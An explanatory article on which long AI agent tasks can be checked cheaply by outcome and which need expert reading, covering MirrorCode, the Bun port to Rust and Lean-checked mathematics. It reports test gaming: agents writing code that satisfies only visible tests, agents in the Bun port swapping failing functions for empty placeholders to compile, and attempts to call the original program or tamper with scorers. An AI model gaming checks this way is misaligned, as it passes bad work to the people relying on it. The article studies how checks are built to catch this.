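# Which long AI tasks can be checked cheaply by their outcome, and which must be read

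## What makes a finished piece of work cheap or costly to check

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. Agents now take on tasks that would occupy a skilled person for hours, and sometimes for days or weeks. Someone then has to judge whether the result is good. Some results take very little effort to check. Anyone can run a program against a set of tests, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But an expert has to read other kinds of work, such as a market analysis, to judge them.

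The usual measure of the length of these tasks is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best-known figures come from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces them from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few tasks that could help set an upper limit. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports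 that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Lee points out that the tasks used to measure the time horizon are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while in a real workplace people may not even agree on whether somebody did a task well. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of agents, he estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Ease of checking can explain only part of that gap, because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist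 may be up to ten times faster.

### Outcome checks and reading

An outcome check evaluates finished work by running or measuring something, without reading how the agent made it. The checker is the test suite, proof checker, simulator or metric that performs the check. Some checkers compare the work with a reference, meaning a trusted program, model or answer whose output the new work must match.

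Reading is expert inspection of the work itself, such as its text, code, reasoning or design. A rubric, a list of separate criteria that a person or model uses to grade the work, can make reading more uniform. A model grader, an AI model that grades work in place of a person, can make it cheaper. Neither turns reading into an outcome check, because the verdict still rests on an opinion about the work itself.

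Any check can accept bad work, which is a false pass, or reject good work, which is a false fail. One common source of false passes is that an agent that can see the tests can write code that satisfies them and little else. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works, guard against this. Checks also depend on a specification, the written statement of what the work must do. Verification checks that the work meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified work is what the user needs. A program can pass every test in its specification and still not be what the user needs.

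The cost of checking matters when training a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. It can't learn without a score, and no company can pay experts to read every attempt. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

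Once people put agents to work, expert time is the scarce resource. OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, give agents an estimated success rate of 35% in October 2026 on research assignments that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Someone has to find out which assignments succeeded, and those that look complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. In the worst case, described by Husain (2026) in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, users redo the work from scratch to check it, so the agent saves them nothing.

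### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the difference between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking the solution. He uses "verify" for any kind of checking, which is looser than the sense above. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, his first example is sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks have no such gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one.

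Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

Instagram is a weaker example of easy checking than sudoku, because a quick check covers only a small part of what the engineers spent years on. A layperson can confirm in a few minutes that photographs upload and comments appear, but not that the site stores passwords safely or can handle a hundred million visitors.

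People can make work easier to check by preparing for the check. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading through code. The producer of the work can also prepare the check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of primality certificates. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the computer that does it can output a short certificate that another computer can check quickly. For some optimisation problems, a large machine can likewise find the best solution and produce evidence that no better one exists, which a phone could check.

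Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as accept or reject them.

He concludes from these properties that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He calls this the verifier's law. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, has all five properties.

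Wei's claim is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a law. He describes a proportional relationship but gives no unit for measuring verifiability. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore supports the claim that models quickly solve tasks that are easy to check, but it provides little evidence about how quickly they solve other tasks.

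Andrej Karpathy, also an AI researcher, reaches a similar view from the history of computing. In *Verifiability*, he writes that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify it as a routine, as with typing or bookkeeping. Programmers wrote those routines by hand. Now developers set an objective and let training search for a neural network that meets it, so the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result. He says a model needs to practise in an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start from the beginning), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt).

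Wei's list doesn't include resetting, which may be the hardest condition to meet for long tasks. A coding exercise can be restarted in seconds, but a real company can't be restored to its earlier state, with the same customers, so that an agent can try the quarter again. Karpathy expects progress on tasks that models can't practise to depend on imitation or on skills carrying over from tasks they did practise, and this is how he explains the uneven abilities of current models.

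Easy checks remain useful after training. An agent can write code, run the tests, see what failed and try again until the result is satisfactory. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) credits this loop with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

METR's November results fit the pattern. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks don't show that difficulty of checking caused the poor results, because tasks that are hard to check may be hard in other ways too. Whether a task can be checked can also change as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports how 12 models spanning three years did on one research-reproduction task. The oldest models' attempts were so far from correct that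 a check would have had nothing to grade. Anyone who saw only those attempts might have concluded that the task could not be checked.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues against a common intuition behind Wei's examples, that checking work is generally easier than doing it. The intuition owes much to P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the conjecture is that some of them are hard to solve. It therefore compares solving with checking only among problems already known to be easy to check. As an example outside that class, the post uses programs that halt, meaning they finish instead of running forever. Writing such a program is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether any given program halts.

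One commenter in the thread argues from ordinary experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The checker also doesn't have to decide borderline cases. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and receives one that is barely taller than that, can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who receives a baffling program can ask for one that obviously halts.

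Checking works less well when the producer has an interest in getting bad work through. Another commenter replies that reviewers find papers easy to review because nobody expects them to catch every error. Secure software is easier to write than to certify as secure, because the checker has to look everywhere an attacker could hide a single flaw.

Defenders of checking reply that a meaningful chance of catching a cheat may be enough for delegating work, and that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, which an AI system could do. One commenter cites the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code and a layperson can recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. Opponents regard the shortage of known counterexamples as weak evidence, since people would rarely notice a flaw they cannot recognise.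 Another commenter asks how anyone would know when to stop, since a person can fix every flaw that an AI system reports and still have no grounds for believing that none remain.

People disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the checker is given. According to one reply, no general method can determine whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is mechanical. Another reply gives the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Producing one takes a single multiplication, but a checker who sees only the product must factor it. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker no longer has to do this.

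Formal research gives some support to the popular belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements already supplied. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make that belief precise in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result on the limits of what any procedure can decide about programs, for both tasks. Being given the statement therefore helps, but some checks remain impossible.

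A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post about the dispute, found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. For long agent tasks, the thread supports a narrower claim than either side makes. Checking is easy when the claim is that something exists, such as a solution or a particular bug, and the producer supplies it. It is hard to check that something does not exist, such as any remaining bug, and harder still if the producer gains from hiding it. An expert who signs off on a month of work is usually making this harder kind of claim.

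### Expensive, slow, noisy and disputed checks

A task can be hard to check for several reasons, which need different remedies. Wei's properties are convenient for separating these reasons, because a task can lack one property and still have the others.

For some checks, the only obstacle is expense. An answer exists and experts would agree on it, but finding it takes many hours or a costly experiment, so spending more money can solve the problem. More money may also make it possible to evaluate skills that can't be tested separately. *benchmarking real work* proposes giving an agent one ambitious research goal, which forces it to set priorities and manage resources, and then measuring how well it did on the whole. Such evaluations can be very expensive.

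Other checks are slow. Testing the bison diet takes years because researchers have to wait for people to age, and a larger budget can't shorten that wait. An AI trainer who relies on checks this slow gets very few scores.

A quick, automatic check can still be noisy. METR gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in as little time as possible, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The check essentially just times the training. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that careful verification showed the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. More runs reduce this kind of noise but cost more money.

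Disputed work is hard to check because competent people disagree about what a good result would be. Even after reading everything, they may not agree on whether a strategy paper is wise or a research direction is promising. Adding readers will show how wide the disagreement is but won't settle it.

*LLM verification* (2025) argues that work, including prose, is easy to check where human judgement is the ground truth and hard to check where the truth depends on the outside world. A language model trained on human writing may be good at judging whether readers will find a report clear, but whether the factory in the report will make a profit depends on the factory. If that is right, judging style and argument should get easier with model graders well before judging forecasts does, though how much easier depends on how closely the graders agree with experts.

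### The cost of each check

A short formula puts the main costs side by side. The cost per check is

F/N + m + a·e

where F is the cost of building the checker, N the number of outputs it judges, m the cost of each use, a the chance that an output is bad and passes, and e the harm that results when this happens. All the costs here are in expert-hours.

The following invented figures illustrate the first two terms. A test suite takes 40 expert-hours to build and 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, to run on each output. An expert takes 3 hours to read each output instead. For 13 outputs, the suite takes 40.26 hours in total and reading takes 39. For 14, the suite takes 40.28 hours and reading takes 42, so the suite takes less time only if there are at least 14 outputs to check.

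The 40-hour figure is plausible. *90 of human expertise is not verifiable*, a page from the data vendor Pareto, estimates that developing one training task, including designing its checker, takes a single expert 30 to 40 hours. In one of Pareto's projects, about 70% of the tasks also needed adjustment because they were too easy or too hard for the models. The estimate comes from Pareto itself, which has an interest in making such work look hard.

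The 40 hours needed to build a checker matter little in training. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at the task, each check takes about 86 seconds of expert time, including a share of the building time, while reading all the attempts would take 30,000 hours. An agent's customer often can't spread the building time this way, because a long bespoke task, such as moving one company's records to a new database, may happen only once. The expert then has to read the work, unless somebody has already built a checker for another purpose. Husain's advice to design products so that users can easily verify the output is useful here, since it makes the reading itself easier.

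### What a pass is worth

The last term of the formula depends on how often bad work gets through. Suppose, again as an illustration, that half of an agent's outputs are good, and that the check passes 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 outputs, 47.5 good ones and 15 bad ones pass. A passed output is therefore good 47.5 times out of 62.5, or 76% of the time. The same check gives a very different assurance when the agent is better or worse at the task:

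| Good outputs before the check | Good outputs among those that pass | Outputs that are bad and pass (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 3% |
| 50% | 76% | 15% |
| 35% | 63% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 26% | 27% |

If success rates fall as tasks get longer, work that passes a check is less likely to be correct on a long task than on a short one, even if the check is equally accurate on both.

Retries make this worse. Suppose the agent in the 50% row retries each task until its work passes the check, and each attempt is as likely to be good as the last. Then 24% of the work it delivers is bad, whereas with one attempt per task, 15% of all its outputs were bad and passed. If the agent learns which errors the check misses, an even larger share of the work it delivers will be bad.

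Whether a quick check is worth having then depends on the harm, e. In the example of the 40-hour suite, the expert who reads for 3 hours might also pass 10% of the bad work. If half the outputs are good and there are no retries, the share of outputs that are bad but accepted, a, is 0.15 for the suite and 0.05 for the reader. If each piece of accepted bad work takes 10 hours to put right, the suite starts to save time overall at the 21st output instead of the 14th. If it takes more than about 30 hours, the suite never saves time, however many outputs it judges, because the extra repairs take longer than the reading it replaces.

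## Rebuilding an existing program and testing it against the original

Rebuilding an existing program would take a person weeks, but the result is easy to check because the original program's output is the right answer for every test. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares what they print.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used this idea in MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with METR and released in June 2026. An agent gets a program's documentation, some sample tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent must write a new program that produces exactly the same output. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download other people's code to build on.

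### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, all of which run from a command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text. They include Unix utilities, bioinformatics software, interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), and tools for cryptography, compression and data queries.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original program's own test suite and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of a language model. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. Epoch AI considers a task solved only if the new program passes every test.

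The agent can run its code against most of the tests any number of times. The rest, 34% on average, are held out, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

Epoch AI blocks two other ways of cheating. An agent might write a program that calls the original, so Epoch AI scores the program in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. An agent might also tamper with the scoring, so the scorer runs outside the agent's working environment and only compares the recorded outputs. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded, though a more capable agent might still find a way.

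The human times are much less certain than the test results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI. For one program, the estimate ranges from 2 to 17 weeks. Timing people on tasks this long would be expensive. METR staff say they spent several researcher-years collecting an incomplete set of human times for their earlier, shorter tasks.

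### Scores at release

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at release, solving 56% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Models that failed a task typically passed at least 90% of its tests. Epoch AI believes the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 6 to 49 times as many working hours as the agent took.

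However, no model has solved gotree under Epoch AI's strict rule. The best versions, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. The rule gives a false fail for users who never edit dates.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark paper's results for all 25 programs. The models rebuilt 17 of them perfectly in at least one run each, and passed over 99% of the tests in at least one run on each of four more. No run reached 99% on the other four. The models did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and reformats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

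Accounts differ on whether any model has rebuilt one of the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the largest of three size groups, but Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if pkl belongs to a smaller group, or if the paper counts near-perfect versions as rebuilt, as it does for gotree. Line count is a poor guide to difficulty anyway. One of the programs is listed at 87,000 lines, though it only selects and reorders columns of data.

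The release scores don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Scores on Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard aren't directly comparable with the release scores. The leaderboard drops the small programs, usually requires each remaining program in both Go and Ada, a much less common language, and limits each attempt to 7 days, which the 19-day run would exceed.

### The original program as a specification

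A written specification usually leaves some questions open, such as what a program should do with an empty file or a date in the wrong format. An engineer building something new has to ask or guess. In MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program on such inputs and see what happens. The original, together with the documentation and sample tests, is therefore a nearly complete specification of the program's behaviour.

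The original also makes the checker easier to build. Test writers normally have to work out the correct output by hand, which can be slow for a program that does complicated calculations. Here, they only need to choose an input, because the original produces the output.

Testing against the original makes its mistakes part of the specification. If the original gives a wrong answer on a tested input, a new program that gives the right one fails.

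Most new software has no earlier version to use as a reference, and a team that already has a working program often has no reason to build another. Some teams do rebuild a program, for example to move to a safer programming language or to replace an old system that is hard to maintain. A team without a reference can write a slow, simple program to check a fast one, but then somebody has to check the simple program.

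Having a reference makes the result easy to check, but the work may still be hard. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild the program. They generated the tests by having agents try many different inputs on the original. None of the nine models fully solved any task, and the best one passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. MirrorCode's sample tests, which show an agent what it will be judged on, may explain part of the difference in scores between the two benchmarks. The benchmarks also use different programs and tests, so the scores alone can't show whether the sample tests made a difference.

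### Doubts about the results

MirrorCode's targets include well-known open-source programs. The models have probably seen much of their code in training, so they could reproduce a program partly from memory. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that it had some effect.

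Asking for the program in a different language gives some further protection against memorisation. Models rebuilt gotree, which is written in Go, in several languages, and reciting the original code wouldn't be enough to do that. Remembering the original program's structure would still help.

It's also unclear how well the tasks represent other long software projects. A METR researcher has written that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's time-horizon suite, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. Both problems limit how much MirrorCode can help METR extend its measurements to longer tasks, as it had hoped to do. METR staff also note that most tasks that take a person more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. A MirrorCode agent has everything it needs from the start, while an engineer on a long project usually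 has to consult colleagues and deal with changing requirements.

An unsigned reader comment under *The Epoch Brief* goes further, arguing that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall structure, so an agent can split the work into small, familiar pieces. Epoch AI thinks the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. The test results can't show which view is correct, because a badly structured program passes if its output is right.

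### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, which the Rust compiler can often catch before the program runs. Sumner has a stake in the results because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

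Unlike the agents in MirrorCode, these agents could read all 535,496 lines of the original code. About 64 of them worked at a time, and the port took 11 days from start to merge. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work.

Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript. The tests didn't depend on the language of Bun itself, so they worked on both versions. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once it passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

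This project needed little new work on a checker because the Bun team had already built one over several years. The port added about a million lines, so a reviewer who managed 500 lines an hour would have needed around 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read it all.

People still inspected a good deal:

- Sumner spent about 3 hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and read through the resulting guides.
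- He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.
- He read much of the new code side by side with the old.
- He confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried a number of commands himself.

Other AI agents did most of the reading. At least two reviewed each change and looked only for reasons it might be wrong. Sumner then checked that they were catching differences between the old code and the new.

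This supervision mattered most when the available check was weak. At one stage, the agents' goal was to make the code compile into a runnable program. Some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. These would have compiled, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

The full test suite missed some mistakes too. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it. The team has since fixed them all. In one case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed. The crash also involved a counting error the agents had copied from the Zig code.

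The suite also produced at least one false failure. One test gave Bun a configuration text with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the text successfully and failed the test.

Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5% faster. In one test of 2,000 builds, its memory use levelled off at 609 MB, while the old version reached 6,745 MB. He also says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, found independent evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files. Widespread use also tests the port, but it reveals only the faults that users notice and report.

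### What matching output leaves unchecked

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a rebuilt program has 2,000 tests, of which 680 are held out, and passes them all. If the held-out tests are a random sample of what users will do, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)^680 = 0.05

which makes p about 0.44%. The program could therefore still give up to about 44 wrong outputs in 10,000 uses. If users do things that the tests rarely cover, the true figure could be much higher.

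This calculation doesn't help with security, because attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs that cause harm. After merging the port, the Bun team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a failure. The fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times. These runs have led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review before accepting.

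Matching output also doesn't show whether people can maintain the code. Sumner had the agents follow the structure of the Zig code closely so that his team would recognise it, and planned to tidy it up later. An agent that rebuilds a program without seeing the source has no structure to follow. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put everything in a single file, unlike human programmers. Users wouldn't notice this, but an engineer who later had to change the program might, and maintainers can reject code that passes every test.

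## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

A correct proof covers every case its theorem describes, whereas a rebuilt program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, but a program called a proof assistant can check a proof written in a formal language.

### How a proof assistant works

OpenAI's recent mathematical results rely on a proof assistant called Lean. A user gives Lean some definitions, such as what a prime number is, and the statement of a theorem. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library whose maintainers review each addition. The user or an AI model then supplies a proof, usually as a list of short commands. Lean expands the commands into a much longer proof in which every step is explicit.

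A small program called the kernel checks each of these steps against a fixed set of logical rules. It rejects any wrong step, whether the mistake came from the AI model that wrote the proof or from the parts of Lean that expand the commands, so only the kernel has to be correct. The kernel is short enough for experts to read in full, and people have written independent versions that can recheck the same proof.

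Checking a proof with the kernel requires no insight into the argument, so an obscure proof passes as easily as an elegant one. A proof with a million steps takes longer to check than one with ten, but the result is just as reliable.

Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof, either by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by adding assumptions without proving them. These gaps are easy to find because a single command lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on.

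### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Take the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. One way to put it is that for every number n, there is a prime larger than n:

∀ n, ∃ p, (p > n ∧ p is prime)

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". Suppose that the translator writes → ("implies") instead of ∧:

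∀ n, ∃ p, (p > n → p is prime)

The statement is now that for every n, there is a number p that is prime if it is larger than n. The number 2 satisfies this for every n, because 2 is prime. The proof takes one line and the kernel accepts it, but it would still be valid if 2 were the only prime.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean.

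A person therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, but not the proof. On Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems, reviewers go through each new problem before adding it, and a program checks the solutions. Reading the statement usually takes far less time than reading the proof, though the reader has to know both the mathematics and the formal language.

A careful attempt at a formal statement can still leave experts unconvinced. *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems* (Joseph, 2025) presents Lean versions of seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Joseph tried to make them as accurate as possible. Somebody later used one of them in a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow. A member of the Lean community recalled that the collection was mostly AI-generated and "had lots of issues". If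 the statement was wrong, a valid proof of it would not have settled the real problem.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

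Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a machine-checked main theorem and 216 don't. Checking a family's main theorem doesn't show that its companion papers are correct.

OpenAI had checked a smaller release more thoroughly in August, when it published ten results in a 249-page document. Every result came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of those proofs. The company describes the October manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about 50% of the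 results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. That is a little less than the 58% without Lean proofs, so the company may be counting other kinds of checking.

The first errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct statements, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts spotted a significant error. A kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at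 Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, so someone still has to read most of the arguments that interested him.

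The texts can be unpleasant to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

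Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the prose proofs, which deserve less trust if the model often wrote convincing but wrong ones. The failures don't affect how much readers can trust a result that the kernel has checked, because repeated attempts don't make the kernel more likely to accept a bad proof.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

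The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the Lean version as the most important part of the release, since anyone can run the check without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

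The official problem has four versions, A to D, and a proof of any one would solve it. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's public collection of Lean files, summarises the formal version of C as the statement that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.

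To confirm that the formal statement matches the Clay problem, a reader has to compare the conditions one by one. For example, the official wording of C requires the force to fade quickly at great distances and late times. A formal statement that left this out would be easier to prove and wouldn't settle the problem.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the Lean proof with OpenAI's paper and found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen and OpenAI are both right, the theorem is true, but the proof in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to follow, hasn't been checked by machine.

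The Lean proof has passed its check, but mathematicians have not yet accepted the result. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof needed analysis and verification, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The institute's rules provide for a long review before it awards a prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.

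Accepting a proof also involves understanding it. The October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said this proof had simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his comments from the Financial Times, adds that the proof has not yet been verified.

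Outsiders cannot currently check another result. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

### Three ways to check mathematics

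Checking a proof in Lean is one of three common ways to verify an AI model's mathematics. The others are comparing a final answer with a reference and having an expert referee a proof written in ordinary prose.

| Check | Expert time | What a pass covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | Writing and solving each problem once, then almost none per attempt | The answer | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, or a wrong reference |
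| Kernel check | Reading the definitions and statement, plus any human help with translation | Every step from the definitions to the theorem | A statement that differs from the intended one, and whether the result is new or important |
| Refereeing prose | Days to years for each proof | Correctness, novelty, importance and clarity, as the referee judges them | Errors that the referee overlooks |

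Comparing an answer with a reference takes the least effort of any checking method, but it works only for problems with a definite answer and depends on the reference being right. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes its FrontierMath benchmark as a set of expert-level problems that test the limits of the best systems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a correction addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Our World in Data counts 350 problems in the benchmark, so nearly 150 would have had errors.

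If a reference answer is wrong, every correct attempt at that problem is marked wrong. This matters more as models improve, because a model that can solve nearly all of the problems loses a point on almost every faulty one. Finding the mistake requires someone who can solve the problem independently, and few people can solve problems this hard.

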